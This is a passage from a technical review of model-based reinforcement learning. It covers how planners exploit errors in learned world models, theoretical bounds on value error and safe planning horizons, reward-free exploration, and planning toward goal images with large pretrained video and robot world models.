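Testing under the old reward would not have revealed the problem either. Going right doesn't help a robot reach A, so thousands of successful runs could pass without trying the false transition. The opposite error is even harder to notice. If there were a real door to B and the model predicted a wall, the planner would choose the 0.1 in A, and every plan would work as predicted.

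### A controller that put out fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes a case of exploitation in a simple version of the video game Doom. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games with random actions and trained a model to predict the next latent state and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model, using an evolutionary algorithm that keeps and varies the controllers with the best scores. In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts and made fireballs disappear as they started to form, neither of which is possible in the real game.

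The controller had only 1,088 parameters, so exploiting a model doesn't take a powerful learner. But it had an unusual advantage because its inputs included the model's hidden state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This let the algorithm look for movements that directly manipulated the model's internal state.

To counter this, they raised the model's *temperature*, which makes its predictions more random, so a trick that depends on one particular error works less reliably. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested each one in the real game.

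| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random actions | – | 210 ± 108 |

Ha and Schmidhuber explain that at the lowest temperature, 0.10, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the player does. Almost any controller gets a nearly perfect score there, so training can't distinguish good controllers from bad ones, and the one it produces does no better in the real game than random movement. This accounts for the gap between the model and real scores without exploitation. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence of exploitation because they depended on what the controller did. At 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller trained in it did best in the real game.

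### Predicted and obtained reward in five simulated bodies

Lutter and colleagues measured how common overestimation is on five tasks: a cart with a pole, a finger that spins an object, the ball in cup, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. For each task, they trained models on 500 episodes from a model-free agent at five stages of its training. They then ran a CEM planner with the learned models and with the simulator itself as a perfect model.

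The predicted reward was rarely higher than the obtained reward when the planner used the simulator, but it often was when the planner used a learned model. For the humanoid, it was too high at almost every time step. The planner found actions that made the humanoid float in mid-air in the model, and no learned model was good enough to control it. For the other four bodies, the most common difference between predicted and obtained reward was zero, and the planner scored only slightly lower with the best learned models than with the simulator.

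Exploitation was more common in tasks where two moving bodies touch, such as finger and ball in cup. In one typical failure, the planner tried to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. For ordinary action sequences, the model correctly predicted that the ball would bounce off. It predicted that the ball would pass through only when the planner searched for a sequence that produced this result. This is the clearest evidence here that a search can find errors that ordinary prediction tests miss. The lemma suggests that contacts are vulnerable because a tiny difference in position decides whether the ball ends up inside or outside the cup, and the two outcomes have very different values.

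The researchers also swapped rewards on the walker. They trained models on data from an agent learning to stand, walk or run, and used each model for all three tasks. These are the average scores, out of 1,000, for groups of deterministic models:

| Training data | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 898 | 854 | 395 |
| Walking | 931 | 869 | 504 |
| Running | 865 | 840 | 465 |
| Simulator as model | 968 | 921 | 590 |

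The models trained on walking data had the highest average score on all three tasks, including running, although the ranges of scores overlapped. Varied enough data mattered more than data collected for the same goal. This fits the drop in scores when models trained on standing data were used for running, since an agent learning to stand seldom moves fast.

The type of model also mattered. *Stochastic* models, which predict a range of outcomes, scored 750 for walking when trained on walking data, but only 426 when trained on standing data and 328 when trained on running data. Deterministic models lost almost nothing in the same swaps. In two of the four environments, ball in cup and the walker, the stochastic models also lost much more reward when the planner replanned less often. Frequent replanning had probably been hiding some of their errors.

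### A planner with little exploitation

In *Dream-MPC*, Spieler and Behnke (2026) looked for exploitation and found little. Their planner takes five candidate sequences from a trained policy, improves each with a single gradient step and executes only the first action of the best one. On Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing up a two-link pendulum, the differences between predicted and actual returns were small over three training seeds and ten episodes per seed. They suggest that the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step are the likely reasons.

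The weak search is probably another reason. With five independent candidates of equal value, choosing the one with the highest prediction overestimates its value by about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for a thousand candidates. Taking only one gradient step also keeps the plan close to the policy's own actions, which were in the model's training data. The planner used the same reward that its policy had trained on, so the result gives little reason to expect the same accuracy under a new reward. A planner that has to find unfamiliar behaviour for a new goal would need either a different starting policy or a much wider search.

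Even under the original reward, performance fell in some environments when Spieler and Behnke increased planning by extending the horizon or adding gradient steps. They suspect that errors in the model were responsible.

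## How accurate must a model be before any reward is safe to plan with?

If a model's transition probabilities are nearly right for every state and action, plans made with it are nearly optimal under every reward. But the required accuracy grows with roughly the square of the planning horizon, and one badly wrong transition anywhere can invalidate the guarantee. The usual measures of prediction error can't guarantee this because they average over recorded data.

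### From prediction error to value error

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration, limits how far a model's predicted return can be from the real one. For each state and action, take the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Let δ be the largest such share over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only the dynamics are uncertain, then for every policy π

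|J(π, T̂, R) − J(π, T, R)| ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

This bound lets the model misplace a fresh δ of probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, removed the double counting:

1. **Start together.** The policy starts from the same state in the model and in reality, so the two distributions over states overlap completely.
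2. **Track the overlap.** Each step preserves at least 1−δ of the overlap, so at least (1−δ)ᵗ remains after t steps.
3. **Compare rewards.** The shared part earns the same reward in both. The rest can differ by at most 1 per unit of probability, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 1−(1−δ)ᵗ.
4. **Add up.** Summing with discounting, and writing h = 1/(1−γ) for the effective horizon, gives the bound

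B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ).

With δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| γ | Highest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

At γ = 0.999, the original bound is ten times the highest possible return, so it doesn't limit the error at all. The tight bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, and at γ = 0.99 it still allows an error of half the highest possible return.

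A planner's loss can be twice as large as B, because the model may underrate the truly best policy by B and overrate the policy the planner picks by B. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, a planner that finds the best policy in the model therefore loses at most about 1.65 out of 10.

### Low average error is not enough

Training usually maximises the likelihood of recorded next states rather than minimising δ, while the planner maximises reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* and measured it on 1,000 models of a cart with a pole and 2,400 models of the cheetah. Models with a higher likelihood on expert data tended to earn more reward, but the trend broke down when likelihood was measured on data from more of the state space.

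They then took a cart model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 per cent of the weights, that would reduce the reward without reducing the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood on the validation data rose slightly. As a remedy, they proposed weighting training towards transitions near an expert's path, which helped when data was scarce. This is poorly suited to reward swapping because it requires knowing the best path in advance and favours the reward for which that path is best.

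*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests reward swapping directly. An agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The state has 12 entries, six of which have no effect on the task. The researchers added noise to chosen entries of an otherwise exact model. The agent succeeded in 97 per cent of trials when the noise was on irrelevant entries, but in 37 per cent when it was mostly on relevant ones, even though the two models' total errors differed by only 1 per cent.

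In the next task, a previously irrelevant entry, a colour, determined which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. Success fell from 97 to 82 per cent for a model with noise on the colour but stayed at 97 for a model with noise on another irrelevant entry, although the second model's total error was slightly higher. The noise in these models was artificial, however. Error on the relevant entries alone predicted success well for the artificial models, but it did not reliably rank seven learned ones. Another learned model, trained only on random movements that rarely included picking up the key, never reached the goal, although its total error matched that of artificial models that succeeded in 97 per cent of trials.

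One-step error can also mislead when only the distance to the goal changes. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tested three versions of a latent world model in a two-room maze, with 50 trials per entry:

| One-step error, relative to predicting no movement | Success, goals 25 steps away | Success, goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 54% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 12% |
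| 0.116 | 94% | 20% |

The least accurate model was the best at reaching distant goals. Its lower accuracy may not be the reason, because it was also given one past frame while the others were given three. Each model was trained only once. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, attributes the failures at long distance to the planning objective rather than prediction.

Part of the trouble is that a planner compares candidates, and an error shared by all of them may not change their order. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, split the error accordingly. For K action sequences from the same start, let pⱼ be the predicted outcome and zⱼ the real one, with averages p̄ and z̄. Then

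(1/K) Σ‖pⱼ − zⱼ‖² = ‖p̄ − z̄‖² + (1/K) Σ‖(pⱼ − p̄) − (zⱼ − z̄)‖².

The first term is a shift common to all candidates, and the second is the error in the differences between them. The shift was the larger term in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, but in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of candidates more than correcting only the shift. Correcting the shift can also help more, because a shift can change which candidate looks closest to the goal. In a separate test with another model, correcting the shift worked better on two tasks. Both corrections require the real outcomes, so they can only be used to diagnose a model.

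### When a model reverses a ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation only by how a model ranks policies. A model whose predicted returns are very inaccurate is therefore not exploitable under this definition, as long as it ranks the policies correctly.

The corridor with a false door to room B shows how much this depends on the reward. Suppose that the robot goes left with probability p at each step in the corridor, and right otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

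| Reward | Predicted return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in A, 0 in B | 9p | 9p/(0.1 + 0.9p) |
| 0.1 in A, 1 in B | 9 − 8.1p | 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p) |

The dynamics and the model are the same in both rows. Under the first reward, the model can be badly wrong about the return. At p = 0.5 it predicts 4.5, but the true return is about 8.2. It still ranks all these policies correctly, because the predicted and true returns both rise with p. Under the second reward, the true return rises with p but the predicted return falls, so the model ranks every pair of them in the wrong order.

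The general theorem extends this comparison of slopes to policies with many action probabilities. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are those probabilities. At each point, one gradient shows the direction in which the true return rises fastest, and another does the same for the predicted return. The proof runs as follows:

1. **Look for a conflict.** Suppose that the true return rises and the predicted return falls in some direction. A small step forward and a small step back along it give two policies that the model ranks the wrong way round.
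2. **Compare the gradients.** If both gradients are nonzero and do not point exactly the same way, such a direction always exists.
3. **Take the remaining case.** Suppose that they point the same way throughout some small region. The return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its behaviour in a small region fixes its behaviour everywhere. The model and the real dynamics must then agree on every pair of policies.

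A model is *equivalent* to the real dynamics if it ranks the policies being considered in the same order, and *trivial* if it gives them all the same return. The theorem's first corollary is that any two nontrivial, non-equivalent transition models are exploitable on every policy set that contains an *open subset*. Such a set includes at least one policy and all policies with slightly different action probabilities.

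A second corollary is that reversed pairs occur among near-optimal policies and among almost deterministic ones, not just among bad or erratic policies that no planner would return. Small changes to the action probabilities change the return only slightly, so the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best return includes an open subset. So does the set of policies that are almost deterministic but may vary a little. The first corollary then applies inside each of these sets.

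Fully deterministic policies form a finite set, which the corollary does not cover. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* constructs a set of three policies on which every model is safe, but it does not determine which conditions would guarantee safety on finite sets in general. This gap offers little reassurance about planners that return action sequences, because exploitability is also unavoidable on the set of all policies that may change from step to step.

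The theorem shows that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the reversal is large. The proof builds the pair from tiny steps, so the two returns may be almost equal, and choosing the wrong member of the pair would then lower the return very little.

### The safe horizon

A relaxed definition ignores small reversals. A model is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that the model prefers π by more than ε and reality prefers π′ by more than ε. Adding these two inequalities and regrouping gives

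[J(π, T̂, R) − J(π, T, R)] + [J(π′, T, R) − J(π′, T̂, R)] > 2ε.

By the simulation lemma, neither bracket can exceed B. Such a pair is therefore impossible if B ≤ ε. Solving B = ε for the effective horizon gives the *safe horizon*

H(ε, δ) = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

No reversal larger than ε is possible if 1/(1−γ) is at most H(ε, δ). With ε = 1, the most reward one step can give, and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon H(ε, δ) is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. A simpler rule, √(ε/δ), gives 10.

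For ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so a horizon ten times as long requires δ to be about a hundred times smaller. Planning at γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100, would require δ to be about 0.0001.

Most models will do better than this worst case. In two three-state examples with γ = 0.9, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, against bounds of 8.79 and 8.52. The model with the smaller reversal had the larger δ (0.81 versus 0.64), so δ is a poor guide to which of two models is more dangerous for a given reward.

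Planners often search only a few steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) lists three steps for the official version of TD-MPC2 and six for its own planner, with both replanning at every step. These numbers are not directly comparable with the safe horizon, which depends on the discount factor. TD-MPC2, for instance, adds a learned value for everything after its last planned step. If a planner only sums five rewards, starting with the one in the current state, its error at δ = 0.01 is at most about 0.1, by the overlap argument. Its predictions are nearly right, but it ignores everything after the fifth reward.

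### One bound for every reward

The safe horizon depends on the reward only through its range. If someone could show that δ is at most 0.01, the 11-step guarantee would hold for every reward between 0 and 1, including rewards nobody had thought of when the model was trained. For rewards between a and b, the tolerated reversal becomes ε(b−a).

It is hard to establish δ because it is the worst error over all states and actions, including those missing from the data, so no test on recorded transitions can measure it. In the corridor, δ is 1 because the model assigns probability 1 to a transition that never happens. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, or two steps at ε = 1, however accurate the model is everywhere else. Of the two rewards, only the second justifies a limit this short.

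Total variation also doesn't measure how far a prediction is from the truth. If a deterministic model places a cup a millimetre from where it ends up, all of the model's probability is on the wrong state, so δ is again 1. The theorem also assumes a finite number of states. The Lipschitz bounds on distance suit robots and cameras better, but their implications for the return depend on the reward.

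The choice of ε also matters, because a tolerance that is negligible for one reward can exceed the whole achievable return for another, especially if the new reward is sparse. Under the second corridor reward, the real returns of the two extreme policies differ by only 0.9. The model is therefore not 1-exploitable, but the robot that follows it loses everything it could have earned.

### Planning less far ahead on purpose

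A shorter horizon can produce a better policy even when the task itself is long. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, separated the discount factor γ_eval that defines the task from the smaller γ that the planner uses. They assumed n recorded samples for every state and action, with S states and A actions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the planner's loss is, with probability at least 1−q, no more than

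(γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2/(1−γ)²) · √(log(2SA·N_γ/q)/(2n)).

The first term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon than the one used for evaluation, and it is zero when γ = γ_eval. The second is the loss from planning with an estimated model, which rises with γ and falls with more data. N_γ is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ under some dynamics. At γ = 0, where only the immediate reward counts, N_γ is 1 unless there are ties. It never falls as γ rises and can grow to a large share of all policies, so a long horizon gives the planner more ways to fit the noise in its model.

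In simulations on random environments with ten states, two actions and an evaluation discount of γ_eval = 0.99, the best planning discount was often lower than 0.99 and tended to rise with the amount of data. A new reward can change the best planning discount, so one tuned on the old reward may be wrong after a swap.

The count N_γ also assumes one fixed reward. Jiang and colleagues point out that if the reward could vary along with the dynamics, any policy could be optimal at any γ. A guarantee for all rewards therefore cannot rely on a short horizon to exclude policies, though a shorter horizon still reduces the factor 1/(1−γ)².

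### How much experience covers every reward

Instead of assuming a given δ, one can ask how much exploration makes a model good enough. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that first explores without any reward and then has to plan for whatever reward it receives, even one that an adversary chose. It can collect no further data. Their method has four steps:

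1. **Learn to reach each state.** For every state and time step, the agent gets an artificial reward for being there, and an existing algorithm learns policies that reach it.
2. **Collect data.** The agent runs a random mixture of these policies and tries all actions in the states they target.
3. **Build the model.** It estimates the transition probabilities by counting.
4. **Plan.** It plans in the model with any reward it is given.

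For an environment with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Jin and colleagues proved that about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best return for all rewards at once, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. They also proved that in the worst environments every method needs at least about S²AH²/ε² episodes. For a single reward known in advance, about SAH²/ε² are enough, so covering every reward in those environments takes at least about S times as many episodes. With the 100 states of a 10-by-10 grid, four actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, and ignoring constants, the worst-case minimum for all rewards is 16 million episodes, while 160,000 are enough for a single known reward.

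This guarantee can hold even if the model has large errors in states so hard to reach that no policy visits them with more than a tiny probability. This follows from the telescoping lemma, which also holds with the model and the real dynamics exchanged. Each error then counts in proportion to how often the policy encounters it in the real environment. If no policy can reach a state with a probability above one in a million, errors there have almost no effect under any bounded reward. By contrast, the robot can try the false door in the corridor from the start, so this kind of exploration would soon expose it.

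Later work reduced the amount of experience needed. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) drops the separate search for each state and directly reduces the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward. Even less experience is needed if planning will involve only N different rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a bound for this case that grows with S·log N instead of S². A robot with a thousand possible goals would then need only about three times as much experience as one with ten, so covering a long list of goals takes far less experience than covering every possible goal.

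All these counts depend on the number of states, which is enormous for camera images. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) replaces the number of states with the number of features, d. About H⁵d²/ε² episodes are then enough, and at least about H²d/ε² are necessary in the worst case. But the result requires the transition probabilities to be linear in those features, and there is no guarantee that the latent state of a neural network trained on video has this property.

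## How do large pretrained video and action-conditioned models plan toward arbitrary goals?

Most large world models plan toward an image of the goal. As of 2026, this works for short movements, including those of real robot arms in rooms absent from the training data. However, the goals in most tests resemble states from the training data, and longer tasks need intermediate goals. On some tasks, a policy trained directly on recordings does better than planning.

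### From unlabelled video to a robot arm

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model in *V-JEPA 2*, is a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts the latent encoding of a future image rather than the image itself. Its encoder has a billion parameters and learns by filling in missing parts of unlabelled videos. *V-JEPA 2* then freezes the encoder and trains a second network, with about 300 million parameters, on recordings of one type of robot arm at a table. Each action is seven numbers giving the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening over a quarter of a second. The training loss adds the error of one-step predictions to the error after two steps, where the network predicts the second step from its own prediction of the first.

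The planner looks only one action ahead, and each action moves the arm at most about 13 centimetres. This works well for reaching. In three tests, the arm got within 4 centimetres of its target. For one of these movements, the predicted cost was lowest at about half the correct distance. The direction was still right, and a planner that replans after every action can cover the remaining distance.

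The main trials took place in two labs absent from the training data, with ten attempts per task in each. Every reaching attempt succeeded. The arm grasped a cup in 65 per cent of attempts and a box in 25 per cent. When given three goal images in turn, it picked up and placed the cup in 80 per cent of attempts and the box in 65 per cent. Oddly, it succeeded more often at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it, but these rates are only rough because there were so few attempts.

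Planning a pick-and-place attempt, which has 18 actions, takes about five minutes. With Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator that the researchers adapted for comparison, planning took over an hour and the attempts never succeeded. In the new labs, the researchers tried several camera positions before settling on one. The model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and this is ambiguous when the robot's base is out of view.

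### Smaller models with the same kind of goal

*DINO-WM* (2024) uses an existing image encoder, DINOv2, and trains only the predictor. Its simulated tasks include mazes, reaching, and moving rope or loose particles. Later work often uses its Push-T task, in which a round pusher must push a T-shaped block to a given position and angle. Each action moves the pusher's target position slightly in two dimensions.

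Terver and colleagues tested which design choices matter for such models, which they call JEPA-WMs. For simulated navigation, a small encoder, a six-layer predictor and training on two-step rollouts worked best. For real robot recordings, a larger encoder, a twelve-layer predictor and six-step rollouts worked better. Their best models beat both DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two released models on 96 Push-T tasks from recordings outside the training set. DINO-WM solved 62 and a JEPA-WM solved 68.

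Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, train the encoder and the predictor together from pixels. This creates a risk of *collapse*: if the encoder maps every image to the same point, the prediction error is zero and the model is useless. They prevent it with a second loss term:

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

SIGReg projects a batch of encodings Z onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far each projection is from a normal distribution, so the loss is high when all the encodings are identical.

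The model has 15 million parameters, trains on one graphics card in a few hours and represents each image with 192 numbers. It plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the model succeeded in 85 per cent of trials on Push-T, 71 per cent on moving a cube with an arm, 82 per cent on reaching with a two-jointed arm and 91 per cent on a two-room maze.

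A latent goal can contain only the information the encoder keeps. When Maes and colleagues decoded predicted states from the cube task into images, the overall layout was right, but details such as the angle of the gripper were partly lost. If a goal image differs from the current view mainly in that angle, the planner has little latent distance to reduce.

### Generated futures with a learned score

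*Cosmos Policy* (2026) scores predicted states with a learned value instead of their distance to a goal image. It starts from a 2-billion-parameter model that generates a short video from an image and text. It adds separate frames to the generated sequence for the robot's joint positions, its next actions and the value of the predicted state. The same network therefore produces the actions, their predicted results and the value of those results.

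On a real robot with two arms, each set of actions covers two seconds and gives 14 joint angles at 50 moments. The policy learned four tasks from 185 human demonstrations. For planning, the researchers trained a second copy on 648 recorded attempts, which included failures, because demonstrations alone cover too narrow a range of outcomes. One planning step runs as follows:

1. **Propose.** The original policy samples several sets of actions.
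2. **Predict.** For each set, the second copy predicts the future state three times and the value of each predicted state five times, which gives 15 values.
3. **Combine.** If most of the 15 values indicate success, the planner averages those. Otherwise, it averages the ones that indicate failure.
4. **Execute.** The robot carries out the set with the highest average.

Planning takes about five seconds for every two seconds of movement. It raised the average score on the two hardest tasks by 12.5 points from difficult starting positions. The policy achieved its best-known results, 98.5 per cent success on the LIBERO benchmark and 67.1 per cent on RoboCasa, without planning. RoboCasa has 24 simulated kitchen tasks with objects new to the policy, and two of its five test kitchens have styles absent from the training data.

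Cosmos Policy takes its goal as a written instruction. This is more convenient than an image, but harder to swap for something new, because the network learns value from recorded outcomes of its training tasks and has none for an unfamiliar task. A separate vision-language model could in principle judge the generated images against any instruction, but its errors would then become part of the reward.

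### Navigation and games

Maes and colleagues describe most world models of games, such as DreamerV4 and DIAMOND, as simulators for training a policy. A new goal therefore requires more training, as it does for DreamerV3. Navigation models more often plan at test time. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a 2026 study of planning at several time scales, tested the PLDM planner of Sobal and colleagues on 20 new mazes, seen from above, after it had trained on 25 random ones. PLDM reached every goal 5 to 8 squares away, but only 44 per cent of goals 13 to 16 squares away.

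Agrawal and colleagues tested planning on first-person video of people. Each action sets the body's joint angles and displacement, and the goal is a target pose. After they trained the model further to make its gradients more reliable, gradient-based planning matched or beat CEM on this task and six simulated ones, in a tenth of the time.

### What counts as a new goal

The goals in these tests are new mainly in that the planner has not had to reach them before. For Push-T, Jia and colleagues take a 30-step segment of a demonstration, replay its actions and use the last frame as the goal. This guarantees that a solution exists and that it uses the kind of movement the model learned from. *DINO-WM* samples Push-T goals that can be reached within 25 steps.

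In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested planners on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. They added 50 start-goal pairs after they finished developing their method. The existing planner succeeded on 74.7 per cent of these and 67.6 per cent of the standard tasks. The new goals were thus no harder than the standard ones, which suggests that the two sets were similar.

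The robot trials in new labs and the maze trials with new layouts are stricter tests, but they change the surroundings more than the goal. A table-top arm still grasps, carries and places objects, as in the recordings. None of these swaps is as large as turning the ant by 90 degrees, a test that MOPO failed.

A goal image is also restrictive because it specifies everything in view, even when the user cares about only one object. In Push-T, the official criterion requires both the block and the pusher to end in the right place. On 64 tasks, the plan with the lowest predicted cost put the block in the right place 53 times, but put both in the right place only 44 times. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) adds that goal images may contain information that is unavailable when a robot is in use. For instance, a photograph of a tidy room shows where every object belongs.

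### Goals that first lead away from the picture

Distance to the goal image can be a poor measure of progress. To move a cup, a robot first has to reach for it, which can make the view less like the goal image. V-JEPA 2-AC avoided this problem because people supplied intermediate goal images.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) has the planner produce them. It trains two models in one latent space, using about 130 hours of robot recordings. The coarse model F₂ predicts the result of *macro-actions*, lists of four numbers that each summarise a stretch of ordinary actions. An upper planner searches for macro-actions l₁, …, l_H that minimise

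‖z_goal − F₂(z₁, l₁, …, l_H)‖₁.

The state that F₂ predicts after the first macro-action becomes the goal of a lower planner, which uses the fine model F₁ to find ordinary actions. Both planners replan after every step, so the lower planner's reward changes throughout the task.

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm, with 50 attempts per object. Octo and the two π models in the table are policies trained on robot demonstrations.

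| System | Goal given as | Cup placed | Box placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, one level | Final image | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, two levels | Final image | 70% | 60% |
| Octo | Final image | 0% | 0% |
| π₀-FAST-DROID | Written instruction | 52% | 18% |
| π₀.₅-DROID | Written instruction | 68% | 36% |

V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80 per cent of attempts when given three images, but the one-level planner never succeeded when given only the final image. Although the experiments differ in other ways, the contrast suggests that people did much of the planning by choosing the intermediate images.

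The advantage of planning at two levels grew with distance. The next table compares both planners with HIQL, a goal-conditioned policy trained on recordings. The planners use DINO-WM for Push-T and PLDM for the mazes.

| Task and distance | HIQL | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, 25 steps | 55% | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 30% | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 20% | 17% | 61% |
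| New mazes, 5–8 squares | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| New mazes, 9–12 squares | 73% | 84% | 95% |
| New mazes, 13–16 squares | 48% | 44% | 83% |

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to plan routes that require detours. Its planner, GRASP, treats the intermediate states as variables and adjusts them together with the actions. It penalises each gap between a chosen state and the one the model predicts, and adds random noise to the states so the search can escape a straight path through a wall. It also periodically returns to an ordinary rollout to improve the actions. GRASP raised success by up to 10 per cent in less than half the computing time of the alternatives.

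### Instructions, avoidance and combined goals

*V-JEPA 2* and *EpicWorldModel* leave language goals to future work. The π models and Cosmos Policy accept language goals, but as inputs to networks trained on demonstrations with instructions. A planner that scores outcomes by their distance to an image cannot use a sentence as a goal unless another model first converts it into an image or a cost function.

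In all the tests of large models described here, the planner's goal is to reach a state. Combined goals in these tests are sequences of images, which the planner pursues one at a time. The clearest test of avoidance is still the small one by Sobal and colleagues, who made a dot flee its pursuer by changing the sign of the cost.

A goal such as "move the cup and stay away from the vase" would need two cost terms. A programmer could subtract the distance to an image of a broken vase from the cost of moving the cup. But that image also shows the table, the arm and the lighting, so the planner might increase the distance by changing any of them. Named properties such as the vase's position, like those in the design by Tamassia and colleagues, would express the goal better.

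### When a trained policy does better

Liu and colleagues started from *H-JEPA* (2026), a stack of JEPA world models at increasing time scales, and kept its weights fixed. They then trained networks to propose plans, using recorded action sequences and their start and end states. Each network learns to generate similar sequences for a given start and goal. Their planner, CriticJEPA, generates many proposals and uses the world model to choose among them. In the last column of the table, it compares fewer proposals but first improves each with five gradient steps.

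| Task | H-JEPA search | One proposal | Best of many | With gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, two levels | 49% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Four rooms, three levels | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Push-T, two levels | 43% | 35% | 52% | 57% |
| AntMaze, three levels | 68% | 45% | 79% | 89% |

On the cube task, a single proposal at each level always succeeded, while a long search with the same world model failed half the time. On AntMaze, a single proposal did worse than the search, and choosing among many proposals did better than both. The world model was most useful for comparing plausible plans.

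This approach somewhat limits the choice of goal. The proposals come from recorded actions and the states they reached, so the networks need a target state. If the goal is to avoid something, the world model can still rank proposals by the new cost, but the proposals may not include a good plan.

Jia and colleagues found a case where using a world model to choose actions solved fewer tasks than using no world model. For each task in Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, they retrieved recorded action sequences whose starting and final arm positions resembled those required. Averaging the 30 nearest sequences and executing the result, with no world model, solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the world model to select among the sequences solved at most 87.

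### How much search is enough

Li and colleagues looked for smaller search budgets that work about as well as the usual 30 rounds of 300 action sequences. They ran the full and reduced searches on the same episodes and accepted the smaller budget once the data made it probable enough that success fell by no more than a set tolerance.

| Model and task | Success, full search | Search kept | Success, reduced search |
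|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 85% | 50% | 88% |
| LeWorldModel, cube | 71% | 13.3% | 74% |
| LeWorldModel, reaching arm | 82% | 80% | 82% |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | 91% | 30% | 91% |
| INTACT, Push-T | 95% | 26.7% | 94% |
| INTACT, cube | 98% | 3.3% | 100% |
| INTACT, reaching arm | 85% | 3.3% | 100% |

INTACT learns to map a desired change directly to actions and uses search only to refine them. A single round of search was enough on two of these tasks, and on the reaching arm the other 29 rounds lowered success by 15 points. LeWorldModel, which starts from random actions, needed most of its search on the reaching arm. The accepted search budgets can still lower success, however. A faster variant of LeWorldModel fell from 95 to 89 per cent on Push-T with about a quarter of the search.

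More search also helped little on AntMaze. Liu and colleagues report that ten gradient steps reduced the real distance to the current subgoal from 25.3 to 23.0, but that after 90 steps it was 23.4, even though the predicted distance kept falling. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* found that in other systems a longer CEM search even replaced working plans with adversarial ones. When the AntMaze planner was given five times as many starting candidates at its lowest level, its success rate was 70 per cent, compared with 72 per cent before. Yet three runs that differed only in their random numbers solved 46 of the 50 tasks between them, so the model could support many more successful plans than a single search reliably found.

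Whether a larger search helps depends on how the model scores the plans the search missed. In most of the Push-T failures that Jia and colleagues examined, the model gave a known solution a better score than any plan the search had tried. There, a search four times as large brought DINO-WM's real outcomes clearly closer to the goal. On Metaworld, the model never scored the known solution better than the search's plans, and the larger search did not help.

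## How often do plans succeed only inside the model?

A planner can find a plan that works, keep searching, and end with one that works only in the model. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measures how often this happens in thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent.

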